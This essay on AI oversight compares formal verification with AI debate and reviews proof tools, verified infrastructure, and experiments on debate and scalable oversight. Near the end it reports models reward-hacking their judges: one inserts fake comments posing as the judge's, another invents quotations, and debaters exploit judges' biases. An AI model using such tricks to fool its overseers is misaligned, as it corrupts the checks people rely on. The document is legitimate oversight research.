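Debate could help find gaps in a specification. One AI would defend the specification, and the other would have to produce an unwanted program that satisfies it. The judge wouldn't have to follow a long argument, because a machine can check whether the program satisfies the specification, and the judge only has to decide whether the program is unwanted. This avoids much of the trouble with obfuscated arguments, but the judge might still miss subtle harm in a complicated program. And if the critic finds nothing, the specification may still have a gap that both AIs missed.

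Ammann expects this kind of checking to take up more of people's time as AIs write more of the proofs. Her programme funds tools that would show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how groups should decide what risks to accept. Cyclists and drivers may disagree about whether a gap of 1 metre is enough, and neither a proof nor a test can settle the question.

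### Watching the world model in use

Even if people check a world model before deployment, the world can change afterwards. Ammann therefore plans to include monitors like those of Dalrymple and colleagues, which check while a system is running whether new observations fit the model. What a monitor can achieve depends on what it observes and how much time it has.

In the overtaking example, the car plans to leave 2 metres. Suppose the cyclist drifts towards it at the permitted 0.4 metres per second for one second and then swerves to 0.7. The gap at that moment is at least

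2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5 metres,

allowing for the car's own inaccuracy. At the new speed, the cyclist will use up the remaining half metre of margin in 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.7 seconds. The monitor must detect the swerve and the backup system must move the car away within that time. Engineers can time this on a test track with a dummy cyclist.

A model on which cyclists never drift faster than 0.4 metres per second is refuted by one faster drift. A model that assigns probabilities is harder to refute. If it gives a faster drift a one in 1,000 chance at each overtaking, a single case is weak evidence against it. But if the model were right and the cases were independent, five or more in 1,000 overtakings would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so seeing five would be a good reason to stop trusting it.

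Monitoring works best when errors show up before they cause harm. If a model wrongly predicts that a drug is safe and the damage takes ten years to appear, the first evidence of the error will be sick patients. Monitoring also can't detect a change in something that no sensor measures.

### Having a model prove each answer

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier may ask questions over several rounds before it accepts or rejects. It is an ordinary program, which people write for one particular task and prove to be *sound*. This means that for every question, and whatever the model does,

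probability of accepting a wrong answer ≤ *s*,

where *s* is a small number. The limit holds even for a hostile model with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. It says nothing about how often a model manages to prove a right answer. Amit and colleagues call that the model's *verifiability* and measure it on questions from a known distribution. If a model convinces the verifier on a share *β* of questions, it must answer at least *β* − *s* of them correctly.

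They tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model proves it by also supplying the numbers −1 and 3, because

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that claimed 3 would fail, since every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. In this case *s* is zero.

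The researchers trained a small model of 6.3 million parameters and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers. Without any training in proof, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3%. The best method also showed the model intermediate steps of the calculation, after which it was right 98.6% of the time and proved 96.0% of its answers.

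Out of 1,000 answers from the last model, a user would therefore accept about 960, all of them correct. The verifier would reject the other 40, about 26 of which would also be correct. The 96% acceptance rate comes from trials and might fall if someone chose unusually hard numbers, but the guarantee against accepting a wrong answer would still hold.

Self-proving models are an application of *interactive proofs*, the single-AI method that can in principle settle the same class of questions as debate. The two approaches differ in who checks the answer and what the checker needs:

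| | Self-proving model | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who argues | One AI | Two AIs on opposing sides |
| Who decides | A fixed program with a proof of soundness | A person or a weaker AI |
| Protection against a false answer | Holds whatever the AI does | Depends on a capable opponent and a reliable judge |
| Suitable questions | Those with a formal definition of a right answer | Also those that need human judgement |

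The fixed program is both the main strength and the main limitation of self-proving models. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the approach relies on hand-designed verifiers, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task.

Replacing the program with a language model would let the method handle a wider range of questions, but it would lose the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that an AI verifier working near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. The paper therefore doesn't claim soundness, and only tests experimentally whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that even an earlier guarantee for human verifiers assumed an idealised person and independent rounds of questioning. With a learned or human verifier, the method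 has much the same weakness as debate.

A company could still use both for the coding agent. The agent would prove to a checker that its patch obeys the memory rule, and two AIs would debate whether the patch makes the program worse in ways the specification doesn't cover.

### The case against a second layer

Money and attention are limited, so a company that divides a small budget between proofs and red teams may end up with a proof of something unimportant and a red team that had too little time to look properly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that red teams with limited resources or access often miss bugs. The Safeguarded AI programme also had to choose, and moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. These limits are a good reason not to give every system every kind of check, but the second check sometimes takes little work. An afternoon spent looking for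 unwanted programs that meet the image program's specification would probably reveal the missing rule about privacy, and would take far less work than the proof.

A weak layer can also make people careless. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency of people who oversee an AI to trust it too much. A reviewer who sees that a patch has passed formal verification may stop reading it, even though the proof covers only memory. A debate that ends in a confident verdict could have the same effect. Barrett and colleagues worry about the whole safety case, because AI can now generate documents that look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system.

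They propose that whoever approves a system should have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument and use it to make predictions, and should list what they don't understand. They worked through this for a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The exercise led them to change both the system and its safety argument. But nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they devised, so we don't know whether such tests would prevent false confidence.

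A third objection is that a complete proof would leave no errors for the second layer to find. If a theorem covers every input and everything it relies on is right, every valid test of the same property must pass. A debate could then only do harm, because any judge who overruled the proof would be wrong. This reasoning is correct, but it applies only when everything the proof relies on is beyond doubt.

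The verifier for greatest common divisors comes close. Its trusted base is some simple arithmetic, a short program and the computer that runs it. Debating whether 6 is the right answer for 84 and 30 would be a waste of time, though it would still be sensible to check that the program rejects some wrong answers. The certificate for overtaking a cyclist relies on much more, including how cyclists behave and how accurately the car steers. Repeating the calculation would add little, but filming more cyclists could show that the certificate should never have been issued.

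## Whether proofs are coming within reach

Whether to add a second check only becomes a question once someone has a proof. Advocates of debate commonly argue that nobody can produce one for the AI systems companies now build. Proofs about ordinary software were possible, but until recently they took so much work that few people attempted them. AI has since made many of those proofs much easier to produce, but it has helped far less with proofs about how a neural network behaves.

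### What a proof used to cost

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing because he couldn't get proofs to work for large programs. He gives figures for two of the field's best-known successes. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for every line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of proof, or more than five to one. Another 4,000 lines define what programs mean in each of the languages the compiler handles.

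Larger programs probably need more proof per line of code. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other big verification projects, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A statement three times as long would then need a proof nine times as long. Even if the ratio stayed the same as seL4's, a program with a million lines would need 19 million lines of proof.

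Engineers also had to update the proofs whenever they changed the program. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979. They argued that real programs keep changing, and that there is no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

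Some tools search for proofs automatically, so people don't have to write them by hand. Donaldson and his colleagues built one, GPUVerify, for programs that run on graphics chips. It looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one writes to it. A program may have thousands of threads, so the tool examines an arbitrary pair and assumes the others might write anything to shared memory. This worked for most of the programs they tried. But it produced false alarms when a program's safety depended on what the other threads actually wrote, much as the car in the cyclist example sometimes stays behind when it could safely overtake.

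The bigger problem was that nobody could predict when the tool would succeed. It relied on general-purpose solvers, which sometimes became much slower after a change that simplified the program. Engineers at Amazon Web Services had similar trouble with another tool. Small edits to one part of a program broke proofs about other parts, which sometimes delayed releases.

### What AI has changed

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Less than a year later, Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that this had happened. Donaldson dates the change to the models of late 2025. With help from Claude Opus 4.5, he proved a sizeable theorem in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before.

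The most famous results are in mathematics. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which came with a version that Lean can check. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Researchers had worked on it for years, so the difficulty of finding proofs is no longer a good reason to think that proofs about software are out of reach. But the conjecture had a precise statement that everyone agreed on, and most software lacks a comparable specification.

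*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) collects examples from programming. A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 data structures and algorithms from a standard textbook, producing over 100,000 lines of proof in weeks. Programming languages researcher Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line proof in less than a month about the part of the Move language's compiler that controls which code may use a piece of data. His proof is longer than CompCert's correctness proof, though the two prove different things and length is a poor measure of difficulty. In another project, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 intermediate results needed for a theorem about how long a very simple computer can run before it stops.

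A much larger project followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. The proofs total 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a billion according to Keles. Even the lower figure averages about 1.5 million lines per library and is over a thousand times the length of the seL4 proofs.

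Claude also found library bugs that people had missed for years. This is good evidence that proofs add something to testing, because the libraries had already been fuzzed. Proofs were within reach for 123 existing libraries that their programmers hadn't designed for verification, which is evidence against the claim that proofs are too expensive for ordinary code.

The proofs are about the compiled code rather than the source code. Keles explains that this helps because one description of the machine covers programs written in many languages, and a compiler bug can't make the theorem false. The proofs still rely on that description and on a second description of how Linux runs programs.

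Keles describes the property in the Anthropic project as freedom from crashes. Like the first clause in the specification of the patched image program, this property can hold even if the library doesn't do its job.

Companies are also trying to prove broader properties. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic used its AI agent, Aristotle, on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Proofs of equivalence are attractive because the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. But any mistake in the old program must also be in the new one. SF-Tensor is formally describing the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics chips in Lean so that it can prove programs for those chips correct. Donaldson's GPUVerify could show only that such programs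 had no data races or closely related faults.

### Which limits AI removes

Donaldson identifies four limits on formal methods: the length of proofs, the skills and organisation of teams, the tools for real programming languages, and the computing power needed to search for proofs automatically. He expects AI to help a great deal with the first three.

Long proofs suit AI because the checker catches any false step, so a model's mistakes only waste time. Donaldson also sees growing evidence that AI can repair a proof after somebody changes the program. If it can do so reliably, the objection from 1979 is much weaker. An AI agent might routinely do the kind of work that took the seL4 team a person-year for one new feature, whenever a programmer changes the code.

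AI helps teams by letting people use a proof assistant before they have mastered it. Donaldson found this with Lean, but he suspects that people who can ask an AI whenever they get stuck will learn less. He expects fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. Having fewer experts could become a problem, since someone must still notice subtle mistakes in formal definitions, and that often takes an expert.

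Tools used to be a problem because researchers often developed a method for a small, tidy programming language and never adapted it to the messy ones that companies use. Adapting a method is ordinary programming work, which AI agents now do well, and Donaldson thinks researchers no longer have much of an excuse for leaving it undone. He adds that all these gains go to people with access to the best models, and that using the models on this scale takes a lot of computing power.

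He doubts that AI will change the fourth limit fundamentally. A system of 20 parts, each with ten possible states, has up to 10^20 states overall. A computer that examined a billion a second would need over 3,000 years to check them all, and each extra part would make the search ten times longer. A more capable model can't reduce the number of states. For programs with unlimited memory, most interesting questions are undecidable in general. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, presents a related Gödel-style proof about AI as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems.

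Finding a proof is also a hard search problem in general, but AI has become good at it. Donaldson's explanation is that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving the hardest cases of a search problem. Suppose the 20 parts share a printer that only one may use at a time. Each part must hold a token to print, there is one token at the start, and no step creates another, so two parts can never print at once. This argument covers all 10^20 states without listing any of them.

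The short argument exists because an engineer designed the system that way. Most working code has such reasons behind it, even if nobody wrote them down, and an AI that reads the code can reconstruct them. Some programs may have no such argument, and then the AI faces the same enormous search as any other tool. But a company that says no proof is available for a typical software patch should now have to show that it tried to find one.

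### Who reads the theorems

People still have to review the specifications, and there are now far more to review. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of formally verified software by perhaps a thousand. The seL4 and CompCert teams had their reputations at stake, and other researchers reviewed their work closely, with some building further verified systems on it. A few hundred specialists can't give the same attention to a thousand times as many theorems.

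Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties have been proved. He also wants each announcement to list the proof's assumptions. He notes that Anthropic already does something like this, as does Google DeepMind for its verification work on the messaging software Signal. Donaldson recommends testing specifications, including by fuzzing.

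Some software may never have a complete specification. Keles compares a program to a car, where the database is the engine and the user interface is the seat. An engine has a clear job, and engineers can say precisely whether it does it. A good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. He still expects people to prove some facts about interfaces, such as that a button never disappears off the screen, but thinks that a general notion of correctness for them is hopeless. (The button is an illustration.)

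Proofs about different parts of a system also need to fit together. Galois, a company that sells formal-methods work, argues in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that verified systems are still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from each other. Suppose one team proves in Lean that an image library is safe if the operating system gives it the memory it asks for, and another team proves in Isabelle that the operating system hands out memory correctly. To conclude that the library is safe on that system, someone must show that both teams mean the same thing by "memory" and "correctly". If one counts in bytes and the other in blocks, the library can still be unsafe on that system even though both proofs are valid. Galois wants shared infrastructure for connecting proofs across languages, proof assistants and hardware.

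### Britain's change of plan

Faster AI progress has changed what advocates of proofs try to do, as the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme shows. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the original plan in early 2024, under David Dalrymple. The programme was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy such AI only behind a *gatekeeper* that checks a proof of each output.

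The plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and proofs, machine-learning research to produce AI that could use the tools, and applications. In late 2025, ARIA was about to choose a team for the main phase of the machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Each new frontier model over the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities the team was meant to develop. They stopped after ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

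Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She gives two reasons for the change: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first is encouraging for people who want proofs, since the programme no longer needed to pay for an AI that could find them. Better mathematics would do little to solve the second, because even a perfect gatekeeper would protect people only from the AIs whose owners used it.

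The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with computer security. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Many connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect these connections from an AI that nobody had verified or even knew about. This is easier than the 2024 plan because the proof concerns the firewall, which is ordinary software. It also protects against less, since an AI could still do harm without breaking into a protected system.

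Most of the remaining work is on tools. Ammann points out that proof assistants were made for people, who write one file at a time. She wants a database in which thousands of AI agents can work on the same proof, each with its own copy. It would accept a change only if the accompanying proof is valid, and the agents could see which approaches had already failed. Dalrymple adds that AI companies could use the same tools for training. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to satisfy only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a model rewarded for proofs could still exploit a weak specification.

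Ammann still hopes to move from software to physical systems, first machines such as medical devices and then power grids, using an advanced controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers certify as a whole. But the programme ends in late 2027, and she lists how fast it can expand beyond computer security as an open question. She also says that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A checker that protects against false proofs still can't make an unhelpful model look for valid ones.

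### Verifying the software that runs a model

Keystone, one of the programme's new projects, deals with software closer to the AI systems themselves. Donaldson leads it with colleagues at Imperial College and at EPFL in Switzerland. They want to verify the programs that receive users' prompts, run the language model on graphics chips and send back the answers. A flaw in these programs could let an attacker shut down a service that hospitals or governments rely on, or let one customer see another's data when the two share a chip.

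Large programs rarely have a clean specification, but Donaldson thinks the server that runs a language model does. The model is a mathematical function that computes the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's weights and the text so far. The simplest program that computes this function would be far too slow, so engineers use many shortcuts. For example, if two prompts begin with the same long document, the server may process the document once and reuse the result. The Keystone team wants to prove that a fast server with all these shortcuts still computes the same function.

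Rounding makes this harder. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Shortcuts often change the order of additions, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The specification therefore has to set a limit on the difference, or require one fixed order and give up some speed.

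RAND, an American research organisation, also studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, in its report *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Proofs about this infrastructure could support a safety case that depends on confining an AI, such as the one for the research agent in its sealed data centre. They would show that the software around the model enforces the company's limits, as long as the hardware works as the proofs assume.

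Proofs that a server computes a model's function correctly would not show that the model is safe. If the model's weights make it give users dangerous advice, a perfectly verified server will deliver that advice. Correct computation is a clean specification because it doesn't cover whether the function is a good one.

### Proving things about the model

Research on verifying neural networks mostly aims at a much narrower property, called *local robustness*. For example, a network that correctly labels a picture as a stop sign is locally robust at that picture if an attacker who can change the brightness of each pixel by at most *ε* cannot change the label.

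For a classifier that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, this is easy to check. Suppose "stop sign" scores 3 points more than the next label. For each pixel, take the difference between its weights for the two labels, and suppose that the sizes of these differences add up to 200. The attacker can then reduce the lead by at most 200 × *ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, the lead is at least

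3 − (200 × 0.01) = 1,

so this label can't overtake "stop sign". If *ε* is 0.02, the lead could fall to −1, and the proof fails. A deep network is harder because its units switch on and off as the pixels change.

Verifiers have handled some fairly large image networks. In 2022, the annual neural-network verification competition included VGG16, a classifier with about 138 million parameters, but attackers could change only certain pixels. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger, and two prompts can differ in far more ways than a picture and a slightly brighter copy of it.

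Larger verifiers alone wouldn't close this gap, because local robustness is a weak property. It covers only small changes to one picture, so a proof for one stop sign doesn't apply to the next. It also doesn't apply if someone puts a sticker on the sign, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. For a chatbot, a comparable theorem might be that replacing a word in a single prompt with a synonym never changes the answer from "no" to "yes". That could be useful to know, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether the chatbot deceives people.

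In 2024, Gross and colleagues tried to prove a broader property, a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. If a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, it has 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and a computer can run them all. With ten numbers there are about 10^18, too many to run, so a practical proof must use some understanding of how the network works. They found that better understanding gave them tighter guarantees for proofs of a given length. But the weights also contained many small errors without a pattern. A short proof has to allow for all these errors adding up instead of cancelling out, so the accuracy it guarantees is much lower than the network's real accuracy.

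Jason Gross also worked on the proofs for Anthropic's 123 libraries. The contrast between the two projects suggests that skill with formal methods is not the main obstacle. A proof about a library can follow the programmers' reasoning, but nobody plans how a trained network will work, so a prover must first discover why it does, and there may be no short explanation. Better AI could help with this too, by finding explanations that people have missed. So far it has not produced a proof that a frontier model behaves safely on every prompt, and critics are still right that no such proof is available.

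## How well debate decides in experiments

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model behaves safely, so developers who want to rely on debate need to know how often it leads the judge to the right answer. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, and in most experiments that answer is wrong half the time. Some researchers also compare debate with the judge answering alone, which is often harder to beat because a judge may do better with no advice than with bad advice.

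### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing them.

In later experiments, debaters argued about long stories that they had read and the judge had not. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. Many of their mistakes with an adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful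 Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

These gains are large partly because the judges started without the facts. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so a judge could learn what happened in the story by reading both sides. A person overseeing an advanced AI may instead have all the facts but no way to make sense of them.

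In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate using language models weaker than the debaters as judges. In some tasks, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In others, such as mathematics and programming, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when there was a hidden text, but the results were mixed when there wasn't.

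Beating the adviser may not be much of an achievement. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, he describes an earlier experiment in which the AI judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser is wrong half the time and the judge believes right and wrong advice equally often, the judge's accuracy is

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 50%,

which is no better than tossing a coin. More capable advisers also won more agreement and made judges less accurate, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a judge that wasn't so gullible. Training the debaters to win still raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, and training advisers brought no significant gain.

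Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more broadly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the designs of debate experiments don't carry over to other ways of overseeing AI. Debate may beat a single adviser and still be worse than a method that nobody has compared it with.

### People judging current models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. One was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns each, of at most 100 words, and no hidden text to quote from. About half the judges began with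 a false belief about the general topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. But the people who read debates started ten points lower than those with a single adviser. If the debate had only made them doubt their answers and guess again, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. So the 16-point gain probably exaggerates how much they learned, and 57.6% isn't far above guessing.

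An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), gives a clearer comparison because its groups were more evenly matched. People judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. I think the gain of about seven points is a better guide to how much debate helps people than the 28 points in the experiment with hidden stories.

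Carro and colleagues also looked for ways to get more accurate verdicts from the judges. More confident judges were more accurate. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but keeping only those would have meant discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts. Combining the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave an accuracy of 65.3% after the debates, up from 45.8% before. Having the judges discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

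How well debate works also depends on how debaters try to win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs debate who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit human biases, using needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to influence how judges saw the rest of the debate. The debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. Among 369 human judges, these tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

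Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training selects in a similar way, because a debater that plays millions of games against a judge will keep whatever sways it. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to only one side at a time.

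### When a critic helps an AI judge

In training, AI judges would decide most debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when such judges benefit from debate. A stronger model proposed an answer to a problem, and a copy of that model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The study compared debate with an adviser that chose its own answer, so it never had to defend one it thought was wrong.

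They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. F1 combines precision *P* (how many of the answers the judge labelled correct really are) with recall *R* (how many of the correct answers it found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The same formula gives a score for spotting wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. The judge is 80% accurate, but it scores 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

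Debate helped with three of the five pairs of models:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over an adviser, in points of macro-F1 | How often the judge checked the answer itself: with an adviser → with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
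| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a reviewed sample of verdicts that turned out to be right. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with an adviser. In the pairs where debate failed, the judge often stopped checking the answer once a critic had spoken and just summarised what each side claimed. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at checking answers and the judge tests the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can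 measure both conditions before relying on debate.

The gain depended heavily on the judge and its prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because it improved the judge's results with an adviser. With the original prompt but a judge as large as the debaters, the gain for that pair was 3.3 points. A company with a better judge could get most of the benefit by using it. But it may have no better judge that it trusts for its most capable model, and debate is meant for that case.

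Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, further rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts. The theorems about debate, however, rely on many rounds that narrow a dispute down to one small claim. The experiment shows that a second opinion helps, but it provides little evidence that this narrowing works.

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain from a debate in which one side had to argue for a falsehood, while people knew much less and gained more. Tests on AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how debate would work with people, and vice versa.

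### Training against a judge

In all these recent experiments, the debaters had already finished training. A model has far more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. One copy, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

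Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By the end, nearly all her solutions contained remarks that posed as comments from the judge or from Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

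of the gap. Two points is a small improvement, but the stability is more valuable. On a task without known answers, nobody could see when accuracy had peaked, so nobody would know when to stop training.

The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. However, a word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

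They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Bob began to bluff and routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. So rebuttals may help in training, even though they added nothing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, whose critics had not learned to bluff.

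In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as before. This is encouraging, but they call the test mild, since an instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has acquired on its own.

### Overseeing a much stronger model

The judges in these experiments were only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out what happens as the gap widens. (Tegmark, who favours proofs, is one of them.) They treated oversight as a contest and gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess. A player who is *d* points behind wins with probability

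1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

which is 50% for equal players, 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400.

A model's rating at a particular oversight game doesn't always rise as fast as its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the rating stays flat while models are too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. They fitted this pattern to four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about finding back doors in code, and a war game. If the slope is shallow, a much more capable opponent gains only a small advantage over the overseer.

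They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are safer, but every step has to succeed. If three independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimate that nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the back-door game and 9.4% in the war game. These chances fall as the final system gets stronger.

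Debate did best by a wide margin but still failed about half the time. These percentages come from particular games and models, so they are not estimates of the odds for a future superintelligence. But they are a reason not to assume that a debate system that works today will work on a much more capable model.

### Questions without an answer key

Developers most need help with questions that have no known answers, such as which safety research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' judgment on such questions by asking which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had first discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark includes only their strong preferences, covering 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced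 researcher would match them on 77%.

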